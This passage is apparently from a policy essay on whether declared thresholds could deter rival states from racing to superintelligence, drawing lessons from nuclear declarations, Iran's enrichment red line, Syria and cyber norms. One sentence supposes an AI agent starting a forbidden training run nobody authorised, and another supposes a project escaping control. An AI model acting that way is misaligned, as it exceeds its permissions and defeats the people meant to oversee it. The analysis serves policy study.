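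Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that if this is too optimistic, the inspections developed for this threshold could support earlier ones. Abecassis would start with earlier thresholds, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to see, but a threshold based on either would also delay many harmless uses of AI, and a rival would give up far more by respecting it.

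The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage works. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game he had seen, though he admits the sample is limited.

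If sabotage only delays a project, *C* may be the wrong way to describe the outcome. Suppose a sabotaged project eventually succeeds and is still worth 60. Going ahead is then better than holding back, whether restraint is worth 0 or 40, even if sabotage is certain. But a delay of several months could let the other country catch up, and much of the project's value comes from being first. Whether the threat of delay deters therefore depends heavily on how close the race is.

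Better defences would make sabotage even less effective. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI sector more resilient to deter conflict. Greater resilience protects the United States from a rival's threats, but it would equally protect a rival that copied the strategy from American ones. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would rest solely on threats of ballistic missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Such an attack might disable a data centre more reliably than sabotage, but a rival would have good reason to doubt that anyone would order it.

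Abecassis thinks the uncertainty could make a rival either more or less responsive. Cautious leaders might refuse to risk a vast investment that another country could destroy, even when the expected value favours going ahead, but frightened leaders might go ahead because they assume their opponent is already doing so.

### Seeing the trigger

Arnold objects that the number of chips a country has and the location of its data centres, which satellites and trade records can show, may be poor guides to how close it is to superintelligence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies did on comparable systems, partly thanks to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. Arnold would have intelligence agencies also track algorithms, model designs and more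 efficient ways of learning from data, none of which satellites can photograph.

Even good indicators may arrive too late if progress comes in sudden bursts, and an observer would have to watch at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States alone. A spy who learns how much progress a laboratory has made may also learn its methods, so the laboratory's government cannot tell monitoring from theft.

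A declaration could also make detection harder. A government that knows what would provoke an attack has a reason to conceal that activity, and Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. If the declaration made a response certain but lowered the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.7, *p* would be 0.49, slightly lower than before the declaration.

Poor detection also weakens the assurance. Suppose restraint is worth 25, just enough to deter the rival in the original example. If the rival expects a 10 percent chance that the other side will mistakenly attack it, with the same loss of 50, restraint is worth only 17.5. The project is worth more than that, so the rival goes ahead. A lower evidence standard can therefore weaken deterrence even as it catches more violations.

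Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least offers inspections, an escalation ladder and talks to reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM created the problem. It helps less if a state wants its declaration to work, because the cause of the poor visibility makes no difference to a rival that expects to stay hidden. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) largely agrees with Arnold that stability requires each side to be able both to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it.

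### When both sides can sabotage

So far, only the rival has had a choice to make. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models both the United States and China as making choices. His simplest version is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

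If sabotage benefits a state regardless of how its rival behaves, the state's assurance that it will leave a compliant rival alone is not credible, and the rival gains little by complying. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because in many simple games repetition helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later.

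Root is more optimistic when he includes cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, because these could create conditions for cooperation. In a similar model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose to race or pause, and self-interest can lead both to pause. Neither result depends on the states trusting each other's good intentions. A government that fears its own project has less to gain from secretly continuing it.

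The same fear would change the earlier calculation by reducing *G*. Suppose the rival believes that a completed project has a 30 percent chance of escaping control, with a loss of 100 if it does. Its expected gain from completing the project falls from 100 to 40, and the original threat, with *p* at about 0.50, now deters it. In this example, good evidence of danger would do more to deter the rival than making the response certain. But the rival would have to believe the evidence, and it might well suspect a competitor of exaggerating.

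## What nuclear declarations achieved

Nobody has yet seen a rival react to a declared AI threshold. But since the 1950s, governments have announced what might lead them to use nuclear weapons, and historians know a fair amount about how their rivals responded.

The historical record probably makes nuclear threats look less effective than they are, because a leader who takes a warning seriously may drop a plan that nobody else ever hears about. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* makes a related argument about threats meant to compel a change in behavior. States that see a crisis coming can stay out of it, so those that enter one tend to be well matched, and nobody can predict at the start which will win.

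### Massive retaliation and Cuba

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate instantly, by means and at places of its own choosing. Commentators called this massive retaliation. In *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Chambers, Milne and colleagues (2021) judge that Eisenhower's declaratory policy came close to a first-use policy.

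Dulles was vague about which acts would bring retaliation, but he did repeat a warning that open aggression by the Chinese army in Indochina would have grave consequences that might extend beyond Indochina. China sent weapons and advisers to the Viet Minh, but no army, and the Viet Minh took the French fortress of Dien Bien Phu that May. In September, China began shelling Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in either case. Perhaps China avoided the one act that Dulles had named, or perhaps Mao did not want to send an army so soon after the Korean War. Either way, the threat of enormous punishment did not prevent acts too small to justify it.

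President Kennedy's warnings of September 1962 came too late to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba and were vague about the American response. On 13 September he said only that the United States "would act" if Cuba acquired the means to attack it.

The warnings had more effect on Kennedy. "The Commitment Trap" (Sagan, 2000) quotes him telling his advisers in October, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. General Maxwell Taylor told him that American strength everywhere depended on the credibility of the country's response, and Kennedy agreed. His staff drafted a speech, which he never gave, that announced an attack on Cuba and justified it partly as a way to show Moscow that the United States meant what it said.

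Kennedy then made a more dangerous threat, announcing on 22 October that he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring full retaliation. No missile was fired, which may be because the threat worked or because Khrushchev never considered firing one. Sagan worries that a single accidental launch would have put Kennedy under pressure to start an all-out nuclear war.

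### The letter to Saddam Hussein

In January 1991 the United States and its allies were preparing to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush wrote Saddam Hussein a letter dated 5 January. Four days later Secretary of State James Baker presented it to the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who refused to deliver it. The White House released the final text on 12 January, after large parts of a different version had appeared in the press (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*).

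Bush listed three kinds of forbidden act: using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorism against any member of the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, Bush wrote, the American people "would demand the strongest possible response" and Iraq would "pay a terrible price". Bush defined the forbidden acts fairly precisely, but he did not specify the response, even though he wrote that he wanted to remove any ambiguity about what the United States was prepared to do.

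Baker was more definite in person, telling Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. He later wrote that he had deliberately given the impression that the United States might also use tactical nuclear weapons, but Bush had decided at Camp David in December not to retaliate with them.

Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons in the war, but Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and his forces set fire to oil wells throughout Kuwait. In February, Bush accused him of a scorched-earth policy (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991). The war ended that month with Saddam still in power.

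Iraq did two of the three things that Bush had forbidden. It did not use chemical weapons, the one forbidden act for which Baker had specifically threatened to remove the regime. Saddam may have taken this specific threat more seriously than the general one. He may also have thought that chemical weapons would do him little good against well-equipped troops.

Iraqi officials gave a simpler explanation. Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence, said that Saddam expected nuclear retaliation, and others told United Nations inspectors much the same in 1995. Sagan is suspicious of these accounts because Iraq could win sympathy abroad by presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats, and its leaders would rather tell their generals that they had saved the Iraqi people from a holocaust than that they had saved themselves. Bush had also threatened the same response if Iraq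 destroyed the oil fields, and Saddam burned them anyway. Sagan concludes that nobody knows what effect, if any, the nuclear threats had.

The Americans also had trouble keeping their threat consistently vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would respond to chemical weapons with nuclear weapons. When the administration did not adopt the proposal, he told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change. Another general promised "something terrible" and later admitted he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle said he could not imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then added that one never rules options out.

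Threats like these can make an accident more likely. Iraqi officials said a special missile unit had authority to fire its chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Officers in the missile unit could have wondered the same thing, and they might not have been able to get an answer from Baghdad.

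### The commitment trap

Sagan lists five things that affect how credible a threat is: the interests at stake, the harm the enemy's counter-attack would do, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the country's reputation if it fails to follow through. A rival can estimate most of these before anyone makes a threat. In Sagan's view, a declaration should change only the last of these. A threat therefore deters by giving the leader a new reason to carry it out, and that reason remains if deterrence fails.

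In an invented example, the chance of a chemical attack without a nuclear threat is 20 percent, and the chance that the United States would answer an attack with nuclear weapons is 5 percent. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 percent. If a threat halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 30 percent, the chance of nuclear use triples to 3 percent. A president might accept that trade-off, but Sagan complains that most advocates of nuclear threats never consider it.

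Sagan doubts that vagueness solves the problem. In 1996 a Pentagon official remarked that the B-61 nuclear bomb would be the weapon of choice for destroying a suspected Libyan chemical weapons plant, and the Pentagon had to deny that it was considering such a strike. In 1998 the head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, although the policy was only that they might be. Sagan would have the United States threaten a certain and devastating conventional response instead, and he accepts that this would deter slightly less.

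Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, objected that a president who has not promised a nuclear response is not trapped. He also could not believe that any president would order one for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) replies that Tertrais himself relies on reputation when he warns that allies would lose faith in America if it gave up the option of nuclear first use. Susan Martin objects in *Correspondence* (Martin and Sagan, 2001) that a country damages its reputation by failing to punish an attack, not by punishing it with other weapons than it had hinted at. If she is right, a conventional response would have protected Bush's reputation in 1991.

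Later researchers tested part of the argument on 1,001 American adults. Participants read that a fictional president had threatened North Korea, which then killed 650 American troops and 1,400 Japanese civilians with chemical weapons. The president then ordered either a nuclear or a conventional response. Participants penalised a president who had explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation but responded conventionally. When the threat was ambiguous, they were no more critical of a conventional response than if there had been no threat, and they disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one.

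This is good evidence that American voters don't trap presidents into carrying out their threats, at least ambiguous ones. It is weaker evidence that presidents don't feel trapped. Kennedy's warnings in September 1962 were ambiguous too, and he still felt bound by them. If presidents could back down without penalty, rivals would also have less reason to believe their threats, so the critics can defend ambiguity against Sagan only by conceding that it is a weaker deterrent.

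### American wording since 2010

US administrations have since changed the wording of their nuclear threats several times, mostly in Nuclear Posture Reviews. The main changes concern how these threats apply to non-nuclear attacks.

| Year and president | When nuclear weapons might answer a non-nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | Only in "extreme circumstances". Non-nuclear states that kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty would face conventional retaliation, even for a chemical or biological attack |
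| 2018, Trump | "Extreme circumstances" could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" |
| 2022, Biden | In response to a "narrow range" of other strategic-level attacks with very serious consequences |
| 2026, Trump | No new posture review; officials say that the policy has not changed |

The 2010 review's threat of conventional retaliation was close to what Sagan had recommended, although Obama limited it to certain countries. The 2018 wording is broader, and a government reading it has to decide what makes a non-nuclear attack "strategic". The 2022 text keeps this category but narrows it.

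In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no formal posture review and that he thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy was very good (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. A foreign analyst might reasonably wonder whether that meant the 2022 text or the 2018 text Colby had praised.

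U.S. nuclear weapons and plans are changing more than the country's declared policy. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a separate review will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, probably including new types of short-range weapon. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colby said the review would not be published. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two senators asked the defense secretary in November to drop the plans. China and Russia will probably pay more attention to the new weapons than to the unchanged declaration.

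### Russia's wider threshold

When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences such as they had never seen. Three days later, he ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes the almost universal protest that followed. Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing the conditions in their published doctrine. That doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state, which gave critics a standard to hold Moscow to.

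Outsiders could not judge the danger of nuclear use by counting Russia's threats. Voice of America and other media suggested that Russian leaders had made 135 nuclear threats by the end of 2024. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from January 2026 finds that most of these were frightening allusions or gestures, and that the status of Russia's nuclear forces did not change when they were made. The exception was in autumn 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for a possible nuclear detonation.

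On 19 November 2024, Russia widened its conditions for using nuclear weapons. According to Savenko (2026), in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины*, the new text replaced a threat to the state's existence with a "critical" threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The published text gives no figures for "critical". Russia would also treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, an obvious reference to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net cites the Institute for the Study of War as saying that the doctrine also allows a nuclear response to reliable news of a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border.

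Ukraine continued to strike Russian territory with missiles and drones, and in June 2025 it attacked Russia's strategic forces, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. In May 2025, before that attack, Putin said there had been no need to. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He added that Russia weighs all the factors and keeps its response proportionate (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). A week earlier Putin had signed a declaration with Trump and Xi that nuclear war must never be fought.

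Nuclear danger may well have made Western governments more cautious about helping Ukraine. But they were cautious from the start of the war, so their caution is weak evidence that Russia's new wording had an effect. The revision did not stop the strikes it seemed designed to stop. A threshold as vague as a "critical" threat is easy to approach through what strategists call salami tactics, advancing in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. The vagueness also lets Russia keep deciding that nobody has crossed the threshold.

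### Promises not to go first

Rivals have generally been sceptical of nuclear promises as well as nuclear threats. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated the pledge ever since. Chambers and colleagues find some physical support for it. As of 2021, China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which made a sudden first strike difficult. But it was also expanding its arsenal and moving towards a posture in which it could launch on warning of an attack.

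American officials did not believe the pledge, as Rob Soofer, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy, said publicly in 2020. Chambers and colleagues wrote their study, which argues against an American pledge, for the office that Soofer then held. Their recommendation therefore calls for some care, but their evidence that rivals distrust such pledges also comes from outside Washington. Indian officials doubt China's promise, and Pakistani officials doubt India's, which since 2003 has allowed nuclear retaliation for chemical and biological attacks.

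The Soviet Union pledged in 1982, under Leonid Brezhnev, not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge did little to reassure NATO governments, which mostly saw it as propaganda meant to weaken support for new American missiles in Europe. The Soviet military still had plans for a European war that involved heavy use of nuclear weapons from the outset. Historians find it hard to know how closely those plans matched the leaders' intentions, because the General Staff's archives never opened and they have to rely largely on East German documents and interviews. Boris Yeltsin's government dropped the pledge in 1993, when Russia's conventional forces had become weaker than NATO's.

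*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines how adversaries received the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. It concludes that a rival believes such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state making it is unable to strike first. Neither condition is common among nuclear rivals.

A declaration that a country has nuclear weapons for the "sole purpose" of deterring or answering nuclear attacks is even harder to check than a no-first-use pledge, because it describes a motive rather than ruling out an action. A president could perhaps claim to respect it while firing first to prevent an imminent nuclear attack. Under either policy, inspectors could count missiles but could not check what a future leader would decide, and a missile kept for retaliation can usually be fired first as well. Storing warheads separately from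 missiles helps because it makes breaking the promise slower and perhaps easier to notice.

A pledge can matter to allies even if a rival does not believe it. Narang and Panda (2021) point out in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* that allies care a great deal about what the United States says, because their survival may depend on its promise to defend them.

### From using a weapon to developing AI

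Sagan describes five ways a credible threat can still fail, and each has an AI equivalent. The threat may come too late, as it did in Cuba, if a laboratory has already committed to automating its research. A rival may stay just below the threshold, for example by having a tired employee approve hundreds of machine-designed experiments a day. The rival may expect to hide its responsibility by running the project through a foreign company. A third country could plant evidence of a violation to provoke an attack. An AI agent could start a forbidden training run that nobody had authorised.

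The commitment trap may be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Americans in the survey disapproved of nuclear strikes even after a chemical attack, so a president would have had public support for holding back. Disabling a foreign data centre would break no comparable taboo, so a president who had promised to do it would have fewer excuses for not acting, even if the evidence turned out to be weak.

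The findings of Talmadge and colleagues are also discouraging for AI assurances. A state that leads in AI and promises not to use its lead against a rival is in much the same position as a nuclear power that promises not to strike first but could. Unless relations are good, the rival will probably judge the state by what it could do.

Most nuclear declarations, however, concern the use of a weapon. A nuclear explosion happens at a particular moment, and despite the confusion near Basra, governments can normally tell that it has happened. They also lose little by going decades without using a nuclear weapon. Companies automate AI research a little more every month because it helps them compete, and there would be no obvious moment when the machines' share of the work became intolerable. The long record of nuclear non-use is therefore weak evidence that rivals would respect an AI threshold.

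Kennedy's September warnings are a closer match because they concerned placing missiles rather than using them. But aircraft could photograph the launch sites and the Soviet Union could ship the missiles home, whereas spies might struggle to find a forbidden AI model, and its owner could hand over one copy and keep another. The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is closer still because Iran's opponents were trying to stop a capability that grew gradually.

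## Thresholds for Iran, Syria and cyberattacks

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it. The bomb stood for Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Netanyahu wanted Iran to stop before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon, so his threshold concerned the growth of a programme rather than the use of a weapon.

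### Israel's line on enriched uranium

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. To make 20 percent uranium, a plant has to remove roughly 965 of the other 993. Reaching the 90 percent used in weapons means removing only about 27 more. Allison (2013) estimates in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* that a country with 20 percent uranium has done about nine tenths of the work. Iran said it needed the 20 percent uranium as fuel for research reactors.

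Netanyahu chose enrichment for his red line because it was the part of the programme that outsiders could watch and bomb. In *The Red Line*, the text of his speech, he explained that enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants, while Iran could make a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that outsiders might never find. He admitted that intelligence agencies had missed an enrichment plant under a mountain for more than two years.

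In the speech, Netanyahu did not specify how much enriched uranium would cross the line or what Israel would do if Iran crossed it. Many later accounts, including Allison's, attribute to the speech a limit of 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, measured as the gas that centrifuges use. Netanyahu gave that figure in a later interview, in CBS News' *Face the Nation transcripts July 14, 2013* (2013). The United States declined to adopt the line.

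### How Iran stayed below it

By February 2013 Iran had produced 280 kg of the gas, more than the limit. But only 167 kg was still gas, because Iran had fed most of the rest into a plant that makes oxide powder for reactor fuel, according to *Reconverting Iran's U3O8 to UF6* (Hibbs, 2013). Between May and August Iran produced another 48.5 kg, but its stock of gas rose by 3.8 kg, to 185.8 kg. These figures come from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the plants.

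Iran could have turned the powder back into gas. Hibbs thought a small, dedicated plant could process about 100 kg in two weeks. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, first said it would take less than a week and implied that Iran had already crossed the line. Three months later Netanyahu said that it had not, but the two men were counting different things. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated at one point that Iran's reconvertible material was equivalent to about 300 kg of gas, though it still considered powder an improvement. The conversion gave Israel some extra warning, because inspectors were monitoring the powder and, as Hibbs notes, a decision to remove their seals would have caused an immediate crisis.

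The line cannot have started the conversion, because Collina and Kimball (2012), in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*, reported four weeks before the speech that Iran had already converted much of its 20 percent uranium. The stock of gas had fallen from 101 kg in May to 91.4 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's 20% Enriched Uranium Stockpile*. Israel National News reported that Ehud Barak, the Israeli defence minister, suggested three possible reasons: public talk of an attack on Iran, diplomatic pressure to keep things calm before the American election, and a wish to look cooperative to the IAEA. Israeli threats may therefore have contributed to the conversion, even though the line came later.

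Iran's behavior as it approached the line is better evidence that the line influenced it. The stock of gas grew by about 76 kg in the six months to February 2013, but by only about 29 kg in the next nine, reaching 196 kg in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013). The slowdown suggests that Iran was trying to stay below the limit, but it could also mean that the government was preparing to negotiate, particularly after Iranians elected the more moderate Hassan Rouhani in June.

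Netanyahu's line at most capped Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium, and it was diplomacy that eliminated it. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement in return for limited sanctions relief, and by July 2014 it had diluted or converted all 209.1 kg it held at the start of the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014). Netanyahu called the agreement a historic mistake, although, as Allison points out, it achieved more than his line had required. His displeasure makes more sense if the line was a stand-in for the whole programme, since Iran kept its centrifuges and low-enriched uranium.

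Sanctions were probably the main reason Iran entered negotiations. Netanyahu said in 2012 that they had hit the Iranian economy hard but had not stopped the programme. But the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of a possible Israeli attack, because some governments may have supported sanctions partly to keep Israel from attacking.

### Sixty percent and the strikes

A fuller agreement in 2015 limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreed limits the following year. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. If Israel did sabotage the plant, the attack may have damaged centrifuges and given Iran a reason or an excuse to take a more dangerous step.

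A limit that counts only 20 percent uranium misses the danger of 60 percent uranium. By the IAEA's measure, 250 kg of gas enriched to 60 percent would be enough for about four bombs. Iran eventually passed the old limit too, and Israel did not openly attack when, by early 2022, Iran had more 20 percent uranium than 250 kg of gas would contain.

Israel waited until 13 June 2025 to attack Iran, two days before a scheduled round of talks between Iran and the United States. American bombers joined the campaign on 22 June. In twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but afterwards they knew much less about what remained. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November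 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Inspectors also could not say what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The head of the IAEA had warned that this stockpile could in theory yield as many as ten bombs. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to advance towards a weapon. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

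A much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Stopping an Iranian bomb was one of several reasons Washington gave, so the war can't be treated simply as enforcement of a nuclear threshold. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December negotiations were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

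Netanyahu's speech cited the Strait of Hormuz as proof that red lines worked on Iran. Earlier in 2012, Iran had threatened to close the strait, then backed off after the United States warned it not to. In 2026, Iran blocked the strait. The American warning could deter Iran only while Iran still expected that complying would prevent a war.

Trump has since come close to declaring a new threshold. On 26 November he said the United States "would absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, but had seen no "real activity" there (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*). He did not explain what would count as real activity.

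### Obama's warning to Syria

President Obama announced his threshold for Syria on 20 August 2012, at what the Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) called a brief, unscheduled news conference. When a reporter asked about military action in the civil war, he replied that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculus, and he spoke of "enormous consequences".

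Obama did not say how many weapons would count as a "bunch", or what the consequences would be. Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*, cautiously described the red line as the point at which the administration "could feel forced to intervene militarily". Within a day of Obama's improvised answer, Democracy Now! (2012) reported it more bluntly as a threat, under the headline *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons*.

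The United States also changed which acts it forbade. Within weeks American officials said that Syria had moved some of its chemical weapons, apparently to secure them, and the United States did nothing. In April 2013 the White House told two senators that the line covered using the weapons or giving them to terrorists, a description that no longer included moving them within Syria. That month a reporter told Obama that his line had once "seemed cut and dry" and asked whether the United States would lose credibility if it did not act, as PolitiFact (2013) recounts.

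In June the American government concluded that President Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising military support to the rebels. On 21 August rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus, and the American government estimated that 1,429 people died. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part. He then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

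The threat had failed to deter Assad, but it worked better as compellence. Obama had asked him only not to use or move his chemical weapons, and the agreement removed most of them, but not all. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Starting in 2014, Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which the agreement let them keep because it has industrial uses.

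Critics, including senior French officials whose aircraft had been ready to strike in 2013, argue that Obama's hesitation encouraged Vladimir Putin to seize Crimea six months later. Obama replies that Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush had a large army in Iraq and nobody doubted his willingness to use force. The critics' argument rests mostly on timing, and the fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president gave Putin a more immediate motive. The political scientist Daryl Press found that leaders in earlier crises judged a threat mainly by their opponent's current power and interests rather than by its past record.

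It is easier to believe that Obama lost credibility with Assad, who resumed using chemical weapons. Even this is uncertain, because Assad was fighting for survival and may have thought chlorine was too minor to provoke a response.

### Biden's sixteen sectors

In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide, which American officials believed was based in Russia, locked Colonial Pipeline's computers and disrupted fuel supplies along the American east coast. When President Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June, he gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to cyberattack. Biden said the United States would respond with its own cyber capabilities if Russia violated these norms.

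The list is less precise than it looks. Its categories include food and agriculture, commercial facilities, information technology and healthcare, and they cover so much of the economy that Biden could hardly retaliate for every attack on them. He also had to decide whether Russia was responsible for criminals working on its territory.

On 2 July the gang REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, a software company, and disrupted as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later and told him that Russia should act against gangs on its territory even if the state had not sponsored them. REvil's websites went offline on 13 July. At the time, outsiders could not tell whether Washington, Moscow or the gang itself had taken them down.

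In September the gang BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, an Iowa grain company. BlackMatter had promised to leave critical infrastructure alone. In leaked messages, NEW Cooperative's negotiator pointed out that agriculture was on the American list, and the attackers replied that the company did not fall under their rules. They were either interpreting Biden's threshold for themselves or setting their own.

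Russia arrested more than a dozen alleged REvil members in January 2022, but this cooperation largely ended when it invaded Ukraine the next month. American agencies reported that ransomware had hit 14 of the 16 sectors during 2021. That count includes attacks before the summit, so it does not measure the warning's effect. Healthcare was on the list, yet in 2024 a Russian-speaking gang crippled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments.

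### NATO's case-by-case approach

NATO has no list and instead judges cyberattacks case by case. In 2014 its members agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Two days before the Geneva summit, they added that many smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. They meant this to counter salami tactics, but did not say how many attacks it would take.

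In July 2022, hackers took many of the Albanian government's online services offline. Investigators needed about seven weeks to support a public accusation against Iran, and Albania cut off diplomatic relations in September. Prime Minister Edi Rama considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. Because NATO decides case by case whether a cyberattack triggers Article 5, it had no obligation to fight Iran over government websites. But Iran also learned little about what would have brought a military response. The same trade-off recurs in the wider debate over vague thresholds.

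### What carries over to AI

An AI laboratory could stay below a measurable threshold more easily than Iran did. Under the invented Chinese note, a laboratory could have someone approve one experiment on day 29 and restart the thirty-day count. Iran would have needed about two weeks of chemistry to undo its conversion, and inspectors would probably have noticed, whereas the laboratory could remove its human supervisor by changing a setting.

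The declaring state would therefore need to watch how quickly a rival could cross the threshold, as well as how close it was. In 2013 Netanyahu warned that faster centrifuges would let Iran "jump the line" within weeks. By August Iran had installed 1,008 newer centrifuges at Natanz, though the IAEA found that Iran had not yet fed uranium into any of them. For AI, the equivalent might be a data centre full of chips and a research system that people still supervise but no longer need to.

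A threshold can still be useful when a rival stops just below it. Iran's restraint, whatever caused it, left time for an agreement. Rivals also probe vague thresholds. Assad carried out small chemical attacks before the large one, even though Obama had never said how large an attack would have to be to cross his threshold. The particular weakness of a measurable threshold is that a rival can plan around it with confidence.

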